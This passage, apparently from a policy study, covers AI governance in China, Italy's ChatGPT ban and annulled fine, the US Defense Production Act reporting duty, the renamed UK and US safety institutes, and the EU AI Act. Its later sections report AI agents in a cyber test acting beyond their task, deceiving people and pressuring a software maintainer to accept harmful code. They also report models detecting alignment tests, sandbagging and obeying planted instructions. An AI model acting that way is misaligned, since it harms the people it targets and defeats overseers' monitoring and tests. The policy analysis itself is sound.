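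Other analysts doubt that rogue AI is Beijing's main worry. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that the government more immediately fears people using AI to tear society apart. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, considers the race for AI inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. The CAC's enforcement record fits both arguments well. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an older belief among AI experts that China was not much concerned with human-level general AI. The documents since 2024 make that hard to believe of regulators, though it may still be true of companies.

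A more cynical reading is that Beijing talks about loss of control mainly to embarrass the United States. Much of the *Qiushi* essay is about global governance, and it attacks unilateral export controls. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", although Xi told his hosts in Washington later that month that AI must stay under human control. The analyst Lian Jye Su told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

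However, officials can reject a foreign proposal and still fear the danger. The cynical reading also does not fit well with the framework, which described self-replicating AI two years before this dispute, or with the May 2026 guidelines on agents, which apply to China's own developers. Officials most likely take loss of control seriously as a future danger, but rank it below social and political stability for now and are unwilling to let that concern slow the industry.

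Legislation could change that ranking. The State Council listed an AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but no draft reached the legislature. On 3 November 2026 the state planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. This would be a real change if "whole life cycle" included training and internal testing, which the Interim Measures leave out, but a much smaller one if companies still had to file only the services that might influence public opinion.

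## Old statutes turned on new models: Italy and the US Defense Production Act, 2023–2025

While China's regulators were drafting rules for generative AI in 2023, officials in Italy and the United States turned to laws they already had. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used a privacy law to take ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supply, to make developers report how they trained and tested their largest models. Both look like conversion, in which officials put unchanged rules to a new use, though the Italian case fits less well.

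### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards may also have leaked. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of it from the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy (Garante Privacy, 2023). It used an internal rule that lets its president act alone in urgent cases. Such a measure lapses unless the rest of the board ratifies it within thirty days, and the board ratified this one on 8 April.

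The power came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 58 lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot can hardly run without processing what its users type, so the order amounted to a ban on the service, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Under Italian law, anyone who defied the order risked three months to two years in prison. Weeks earlier, Garante Privacy had used the same power against Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika.

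*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings behind the ChatGPT order. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal ground for using the data to train its models, produced false statements about people, and did not check users' ages although its own terms excluded children under 13.

On 11 April the Garante set OpenAI nine conditions for lifting the ban (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). Seven were due by 30 April. They covered a public notice explaining the training, a link to it at sign-up, ways to object to the use of one's data or have errors corrected, a new legal ground for training on users' data, and a question about age at login. The other two were a publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, due on 15 May with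 content the Garante had agreed to, and a plan for age verification, due on 31 May.

The condition on legal grounds probably mattered most for the industry. The GDPR allows companies to process personal data only on one of six grounds. The Garante ruled out relying on a contract with the user and left OpenAI to choose between consent and "legitimate interest", which lets a company process people's data without their consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on them. Nobody could obtain consent from everyone who appears on the web, so OpenAI chose legitimate interest and offered an opt-out. Within two weeks of the ban, the Garante had thus accepted that training on people's data could be lawful in principle. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

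### What a privacy law could reach

The table compares the Garante's complaints with what OpenAI changed and with the outcome of each complaint.

| Complaint | What OpenAI did in 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People did not know their data trained the models | Published a notice covering users and non-users | Part of a €9 million fine, which a court annulled |
| No legal ground for training | Claimed legitimate interest and added an opt-out form | Part of the same fine |
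| No age check | Asked for a date of birth, then planned checks by an outside firm, Yoti | Part of the same fine |
| False statements about people | Offered deletion, said it was still researching correction | Garante sent the file to Ireland |
| Failure to report the March leak to the Garante | Had reported it to an authority without jurisdiction | €320,000 fine, annulled |

The GDPR applies when somebody processes personal data, whatever the capability of the system. That trigger covers training, which is an advantage over the Chinese filing system and the EU's high-risk rules. The Garante could question how OpenAI had built its models. It counted ChatGPT's 1.8 million monthly Italian users as affected, along with potentially everyone in Italy whose information was on the public web.

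For the same reason, the law does little about catastrophic risk. A model could explain how to make a pathogen more contagious without processing anyone's personal data, and the Garante would then have no grounds to act. An AI agent that copied itself to an outside server would concern the Garante only if personal data were involved. If the agent broke into a hospital's database, the hospital would have to report the breach, normally within 72 hours, and an investigation could follow. But investigators would ask whether the hospital had protected its patients' files, and might never examine why the agent had escaped.

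The complaint about accuracy was the closest to a question about how a model behaves. OpenAI could delete data about a person but had no reliable way to correct what the model would write about them, which limited its control of its own system. This was also the only complaint on which the Garante made no final decision. The GDPR's purpose did not shift here, because legislators meant it to protect a fundamental right and the Garante used it for that. The ban made OpenAI more open about ChatGPT's data and made ChatGPT somewhat harder for young children to use, and nobody had asked the Garante to do more.

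### The fine, and what the courts did with it

On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal ground before it began training. This is narrower than a finding that no legal ground existed.

More than a third of the total, €5.68 million, was for mishandling the publicity campaign the Garante had required. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its technology chief, Mira Murati, and bought space in two papers without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which therefore also ordered a new six-month campaign. The fine for the data leak was far smaller, which suggests that the Garante put great weight on obedience to its orders.

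OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. It based its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), entirely on which country's authority had the right to decide. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company whose processing affects several EU countries answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main European base. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal case three weeks earlier but did not issue the fine until November.

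The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over breaches that had ended before February 2024 and had sent Ireland only those still going on. The judge rejected the distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The opinion says that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. She added that sorting finished breaches from continuing ones would force a court to examine the merits before it knew who was entitled to judge them. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

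Lawyers disagree about whether any authority can still act against OpenAI. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take over the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). *Establish, Then Escape?*, a European Law Blog article, argues that the judge never showed how Ireland could acquire power over conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, so perhaps nobody can now punish it. The article also applies the court's reasoning to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no base in the EU. On that reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by opening an EU base before any of them reached a decision.

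Events so far seem to fit the second reading better. When Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) appeared the day after the judgment, no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, although several had opened investigations in 2023. The Garante was still waiting for the court's reasons before considering an appeal.

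The judgment leaves the emergency power mostly intact. The court noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. Against a company with a base elsewhere in the EU, these measures can last at most three months. The Garante could therefore probably repeat its 2023 ban against OpenAI, but could not easily follow it with a fine.

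### The Defense Production Act and its survey power

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government make private industry supply what the military needed. The law lets a president require companies to fill defence orders first and pay them to expand their factories. Congress later widened the law's definition of "national defense" to include energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001, according to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a critical brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Presidents also stretched the law on their own. In 2022, Biden used it to speed up deliveries of ingredients for baby formula.

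A less famous section lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Successive delegations had passed this power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also enforces export controls. A company that wilfully ignored a demand for information faced a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual up to a year in prison.

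Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, applied the survey power to "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The US AI Safety Institute, which the administration was then setting up, was to help write the guidance for these tests.

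Until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, the order used three provisional thresholds.

| What had to be reported | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with fast internal connections | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second |

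A cluster at the cluster threshold, running continuously, could reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The threshold for biological models was lower in an attempt to capture dangers that size alone would miss.

BIS sent its first mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. It then tried to make the reporting permanent. Its proposal, published on 11 September (Federal Register 2024), would have required quarterly reports on what a company had done that quarter and planned for the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to confirm seven times that nothing had changed before it could stop reporting. Companies would also have had to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

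These reports could have covered risks outside the Garante's powers. The proposal would have required companies to report test results on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". No other binding US rule at the time required developers to report on self-replication. But companies would only have had to disclose tests they had run, so a company that had run none would have had little to report. The proposal gave BIS no power to stop a release, and BIS would have kept the answers confidential, so outside researchers could not have checked them.

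### Did the order stretch the statute?

Mehra's main objection is that the Act exists to secure supplies of tangible goods, while the order gathers information about risks that may never materialise. The brief also cites the order's concern with discrimination, lost jobs and the labelling of AI content, which have nothing to do with defence. This objection is weaker, because only one section of the order relied on the Act, and that section dealt with security and dangerous capabilities. Even Mehra accepts that Biden could plausibly derive the reporting duty from the wording of the survey power. The stronger objection is about purpose, since a government normally uses an industrial survey to find out whether an industry can supply what is needed, whereas a standing duty to report dangerous test results looks more like safety regulation.

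BIS responded by justifying the whole reporting duty in terms of supply. It argued that military contractors would build these models into aircraft and cybersecurity tools, so the government needed to know how many firms were developing them, whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could tamper with them. It also wanted to know "whether action is necessary to stimulate development". The statute therefore affected the duty's purpose, at least on paper. The questions about weapons and self-replication stayed in, but the same reports would also have helped the government promote the industry. Combining safety oversight with promotion had caused trouble for the Atomic Energy Commission.

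Critics also attacked the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing power as the test, on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation. OpenAI's o1, released in the month of the proposal, supported that view because it gained much of its ability from computing done while answering a question, and less from extra computing in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. They discuss a Californian bill with the same threshold, but their argument also applies to the federal one. The order did tell the Commerce Department to update its conditions regularly, which would have reduced the danger of drift.

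No court ruled on these objections. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had issued a final rule. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, and Trump soon used it to try to increase the mining and processing of minerals. Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration's Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production* describes a later order that gave the head of a federal development-finance agency several powers under the Act, including the power to assess the industrial base. This use is much closer to what Congress had in mind in 1950 than the revoked order was.

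### Why the Italian power lasted longer

Both cases match the theory's account of how a conversion begins. The Garante needed ten days and one signature, the American government needed less than three months, and neither needed new legislation. Italy's ban and the American survey produced results at once, but the slower measures meant to make them last, a fine in Italy and a permanent rule in the US, both failed. The American duty lasted less than fifteen months, which fits the expectation that conversions are easy to reverse. The Garante lost its fine but has kept using the same law. Its ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, and it has fined the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. Garante Privacy (2026) also reported a formal warning to people who use tools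 such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to make deepfakes.

The most obvious reason is who held the discretion. Italy's parliament elects the Garante's four board members for seven years, and EU law forbids governments to instruct them. The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, publicly called the ChatGPT ban excessive but could not lift it. In Washington the power belonged to the president, who had delegated it, and the next president could take it back by signing an order. If BIS had finished its rule, Trump's officials would normally have needed a new round of public comment to repeal it. They could still have declined to enforce it in the meantime, so a final rule would probably have prolonged the duty by some months.

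A second reason is that the Garante hardly reinterpreted the GDPR. Legislators had written it to cover any technology that processes personal data, and OpenAI was doing so on a huge scale. Capoccia thinks theorists of gradual change overlook this possibility, that a rule still works as intended. A future board that wanted to drop the policy would have to explain why an ordinary privacy duty did not apply to AI companies. The American reading of the Defense Production Act depended on treating tests for biological weapons as a question of industrial supply. Trump did not have to refute that reading, because nothing in the Act obliged a president to ask for the test results.

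People outside the Italian authority also had a stake in its reading of data protection law. Anyone in the EU can complain to a data protection authority, and authorities in several other countries opened cases on ChatGPT within months. Like the civil rights groups that brought cases to the US employment commission, these complainants and authorities kept pursuing the issue when a single official might have dropped it. The reports required under the US Defense Production Act were confidential, so no outside group could use them or easily tell what the country lost when they stopped.

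The Italian ban also led OpenAI to make changes it had little reason to undo, such as its privacy notice and opt-out form. The Cross-Border Data Forum says pressure from regulators also pushed large AI companies to set up in Europe, though OpenAI's Irish subsidiary predates the ban by six days. The American survey only required companies to provide information, so they had nothing left to comply with once the government stopped asking.

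## Safety institutes inside science and standards bodies, 2023–2026

Britain and the United States created their AI safety institutes in November 2023 specifically to study the safety of advanced AI, whereas the agencies in the previous section already had other work. Both governments placed the new institutes inside existing organisations, a science ministry in Britain and a measurement agency in the United States. In 2025 both removed the word "safety" from the institutes' names. The pair is the most direct test of purpose shift because each institute has a founding aim on record and a dated change to compare with it. Neither can enforce anything, so the evidence has to come from their mandates, money, staff and published work.

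### Britain's institute before the new name

In 2023 British ministers set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, gave it an initial £100 million and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it. That November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The UK government said AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. AISI would test advanced models, do its own research, and pass its findings to ministers, companies and other governments. Companies would share information voluntarily. AISI would not certify any system as safe or have any say in whether a company released it.

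AISI planned to test models in four areas. In one of these, loss of control, it would measure whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people tried to intervene, and possibly whether it could help build more powerful systems. Its tests of effects on society would cover manipulation and damage to democracy as well as bias. According to The Independent, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said at the time that AISI would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all".

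AISI soon narrowed its attention. One of the case studies it published in February 2024 tested language models for bias by asking them to give career advice to people of different backgrounds. Its next set of results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, the abilities of AI agents, and the strength of models' safeguards. Bias was still part of AISI's mandate, but its researchers were already spending most of their effort on other topics.

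### The renaming of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had belittled concerns about AI safety, and Britain and the United States had declined to sign the final declaration.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said AISI would now focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless insisted that its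 work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had concentrated on security from the start.

Ten days later Kyle told MPs that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). This was mostly true of AISI's published tests but not of its official remit, which had included bias and discrimination. In a letter to the Commons science committee the same day, Kyle (2025) said his department would instead handle bias through a grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

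The letter also gave AISI two instructions that received less attention. The first was to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which clearly included Chinese models. The second was to consider risks beyond people misusing AI. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. This suggests he did not want AISI to abandon its work on loss of control.

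By the test in the opening section, dropping bias is a real loss, because AISI had done some work on it, but the loss is small relative to what AISI had published. The exclusion of freedom of speech is stranger, because AISI had planned to study disinformation but had never set out to police speech. Kyle was probably answering American critics who equated AI safety with censorship.

### Money, staff and research since the renaming

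An institute can quietly stop acting on its mandate while the mandate stays in place, so AISI's spending, staffing and publications are more useful evidence than the mandate itself.

AISI reports funding of £66 million a year. The taskforce's initial £100 million was meant to last more than a year, so the figures are not evidence of a cut. Neither figure is broken down by purpose. An older, undated AISI page listed over 30 technical staff, and AISI now has more than 100. When AISI published its first trends report in December 2025, the government called AISI's testing team the largest of any state-backed AI body.

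AISI's leadership came from both security and AI research. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. The chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about loss of control. AISI hired from the intelligence world but did not replace its alignment researchers. Replacing them would have been the clearest sign that its purpose had shifted.

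After ministers renamed AISI to emphasise security, its grants shifted toward alignment risk, which critics of the new name had not expected. Before the renaming, its main grant programme, worth £8.5 million, paid for research on how society could withstand the effects of AI, such as deepfakes. Since then the largest has been the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. AISI puts its grants at more than £15 million in all.

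AISI's research list still includes alignment, the control of systems that may be misaligned, and models' ability to copy themselves or evade people. It also includes "human influence", the use of AI to change people's views. AISI's work on this included a study of political persuasion in *Science*. In June 2026 AISI released a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. AISI therefore kept some of its original interest in society after the renaming, but dropped the study of unfair treatment.

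AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together tests since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety. It covered more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the best models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. In the same month as the report, AISI published a study comparing ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse in a test than it could. Sandbagging matters to an institute that relies on testing because it could make every other result misleading.

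On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science ministry, which had housed AISI, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of getting the civil service to use AI, and a new AI Taskforce would pursue growth. An office that promotes a technology and also houses the people who test it resembles the arrangement that caused trouble for nuclear and offshore regulators. The danger is smaller here because AISI issues no licences, but it depends on ministers for its funding and its audience.

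### Agents that went beyond their task

Six days after that announcement, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces this to a routine test of hacking ability, in which AI agents had to solve an exercise on a simulated network. The testers had run it 122 times with seven models. In these runs, agents took the nineteen unauthorised actions mentioned in the opening section, all on the open internet.

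Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was avoided only because a person was vigilant.

The test itself was part of the cause. To measure the most that the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that the agent believed there was no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where the task was solvable. AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real. No agent tried to break out of its isolated environment, but agents did use deception without being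 asked to.

The exercise was meant to measure misuse, which the new name emphasises, but it produced some of the best public evidence on misalignment. AISI responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, limiting internet access and monitoring tests as they ran, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it had resumed most testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A body concerned only with security could have treated the episode as a breach and done no more, but AISI also investigated it as a failure of alignment. It published its findings, including its own mistake in not reconsidering internet access as models improved.

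In September the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister about the separate intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting rules applied and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Kyle had said in late 2024 that he intended to make such commitments binding. Nearly two years later, AISI could investigate its own incident thoroughly but still relied on companies' cooperation to investigate incidents inside them.

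### Models that are harder to monitor

If developers cannot guarantee that an agent will behave, they can monitor it and intervene. Usually, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. A model is "monitorable" to the extent that this review would catch it doing something wrong. The method works less well if the model stops writing out its reasoning, if the written reasoning doesn't match what the model is doing, or if the model can detect when it is being tested.

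On 2 December 2026 AISI published findings from its tests of pre-release models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of how the model would act if it believed nobody was checking.

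This casts doubt on AISI's method, because AISI relies on tests before release to warn the government. The research is also plainly about loss of control, nearly two years after the change of name, and AISI stated, "Alignment is not solved".

AISI's directors had raised the same concern with the prime minister a few days earlier in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement much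 closer. Burnham made human control the core of his policy and said he wanted an agreement on AI among the G20 countries, whose summit Britain will host in 2027. The institute, though renamed, was still pursuing its founding mission of minimising surprise.

### An American institute in a measurement agency

Harris announced the American institute with a deliberately broad meaning of safety, and the Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST began in 1901 as the agency responsible for the country's weights and measures. Its official mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement and standards. It writes voluntary guidelines for companies and does not license or fine them. Its 2023 framework for managing AI risk listed safety alongside security, privacy and fairness as features of trustworthy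 AI.

The new institute had much less money than the British one, with Congress allowing it up to $10 million in 2024. It hired Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, as head of AI safety. It also signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models, according to *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*. It and AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The published results covered biology, hacking, and models' skill at software and AI development, which bears on whether AI could speed up its own improvement. They did not cover discrimination. Like AISI, the American institute worked on a narrower range of harms than its founders had described.

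The US AI Safety Institute's position weakened in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had given the institute many of its tasks. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In March, Wired reported that the institute's new agreement for outside research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and included a request to help reduce "ideological bias".

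On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security measures. The complaint did not fit the institute well, because it had no power to censor or regulate, although companies may feel pressure to follow a government guideline.

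CAISI stayed in NIST and kept some of the old work. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement added the tasks of assessing rival countries' AI systems for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, tracking international competition in AI, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It does not mention deception, self-replication or resistance to human control. The words "such as" allow for other risks, but "demonstrable" makes it harder to include these, which researchers can so far show mainly in the laboratory.

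An early test under the new name followed the new priorities closely. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on ability, cost and security. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in material they read. CAISI also found four times as many Chinese government narratives in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models'. The security results are useful to anyone deciding which model to install, but counting a foreign government's talking points belongs to national security and content control, and comparing costs is industrial promotion.

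Some work on AI control stayed in federal policy under other descriptions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked CAISI to help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its risk framework.

The table sets out what each renaming changed, using the seven purposes from the opening section.

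| Purpose | British institute after February 2025 | American institute after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Kept, and more prominent | Kept, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Loss of control and misalignment | Kept, with more grants and research | Absent from the stated tasks |
| National security | More prominent, with defence and police partners | More prominent, with tests of rival countries' models |
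| Ordinary product harm | Marginal before and after | Only through voluntary guidelines |
| Content and child protection | Child abuse images added, free speech excluded | Hidden foreign influence added, "censorship" condemned |
| Rights and discrimination | Moved to other government programmes | Absent from the stated tasks |
| Industrial promotion | Growth named as a benefit of the work | A task in itself, including opposition to foreign rules |

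The American mandate changed more than the British one, and part of the reason may be the agencies that hosted the institutes. NIST existed to help American industry compete, so a secretary who wanted a "pro-innovation" institute only had to align it with NIST's existing mission. The British science ministry also wanted growth, but it had let AISI recruit and operate like a start-up, with its own research agenda and a budget several times larger than the American institute's. That independence may have made it easier for AISI to keep its original purpose when ministers' priorities changed.

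### The network of institutes

Britain, the United States and eight other members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Schwab et al.), a title that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

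The new title fits the network's work fairly well, because members had spent most of their joint effort on how to test models. In one exercise, published in July 2025, they tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, and compared how different institutes ran the same tests. Members can also agree on measurement without agreeing on which risks worry them, which is useful when one of them has instructions to resist foreign regulation. But the title doesn't show that governments founded the network because they worried about dangerous AI.

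The word "safety" is still used elsewhere. Australia calls its new body an AI Safety Institute, and AISI signed an agreement with it in May 2026 to share research and testing methods.

### Did "security" abandon safety or protect it?

Critics of the British renaming objected to different things. Meyer (2025) presented it as a retreat from safety in general in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the end of work on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. It feared the government was moving toward using frontier AI in defence despite the security weaknesses of such systems.

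Birtwistle's complaint holds up. AI Now's is harder to judge, because AISI's published work concerns the dangers of AI and not its military use, while work for the defence ministry might never become public. If safety means preventing catastrophe, the claim that AISI abandoned safety in general does not fit the evidence. Grants for alignment grew, the research continued, and the institute gave its starkest public warnings about loss of control in 2026. Singhal objects, more subtly, that security, unlike safety in the engineers' sense, means enforcing limits that somebody, often the developer, has set. By that definition, testing how well a company's safeguards hold is security work whatever the institute's name, and AISI was doing it before 2025.

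One view is that the new name protected the institute's work. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* and credited support from both parties and industry. But Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation", and found it contradictory that Lutnick promised to uphold national security standards without letting them limit companies.

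Protection is plausible in the American case. By early 2025 "safety" had become a partisan word, as a participant in a White House meeting had feared it would, and the institute with that name had lost its executive order and its director. The institute survived as CAISI, but it mainly kept the testing for misuse, which a government hostile to "safety" was willing to fund anyway. The rest of the founding aim had no defender in the administration. Judged by its mandate and the DeepSeek study, the institute's purpose therefore shifted toward national security and industrial promotion.

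The argument that the name protected the institute is weaker in Britain, because no minister was threatening to close AISI. The name may have helped it to keep working with Washington and to recruit from the intelligence agencies. But its influence in late 2026 probably came more from the evidence its staff had gathered and from events, including a November cyberattack on the pensions ministry in which Burnham said AI had played a part.

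Neither institute had its own law to protect its purpose when the names changed. Kyle and Lutnick each needed only an announcement to make the change, and Burnham moved AISI to a new host with a fact sheet. The alignment work in London continued because ministers allowed it and AISI had the money and specialists to do it. A future government could end that work as easily as Kyle ended the work on bias.

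## Europe adds rules for general-purpose models, 2022–2026

While Britain and the United States were setting up institutes that could only test and advise, the European Union gave itself legal power over the same models through the AI Act, which is otherwise largely a product-safety law. The Act is therefore the most explicit case of rules on catastrophic risk being added to a law with other aims, and it shows which product-safety practices carried over to the new duties.

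### A law about uses, and a model without one

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified an AI system by its intended purpose, but a large language model has no single intended purpose. If a customer used such a model to screen job applicants, the legal duties would have fallen on the customer, who had not chosen the training data and could not examine it. The proposal also did little to address dangers that come from the model itself. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and every system built on it inherits them, so inspecting one application cannot reveal them all.

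National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose models before ChatGPT, without much urgency. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released the chatbot, they adopted a joint position that left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements should apply to them. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for direct duties on the developers of what it called foundation models. That November France, Germany and Italy objected, and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. French and German officials had domestic start-ups to consider, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

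In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a few short binding articles, with a code of practice to fill in the detail. The objecting governments could weaken Parliament's version but not remove it, and the deal reflected their preference for codes. This was another case of layering, though the new rules were added to a law that was still unfinished.

### Two classes of model

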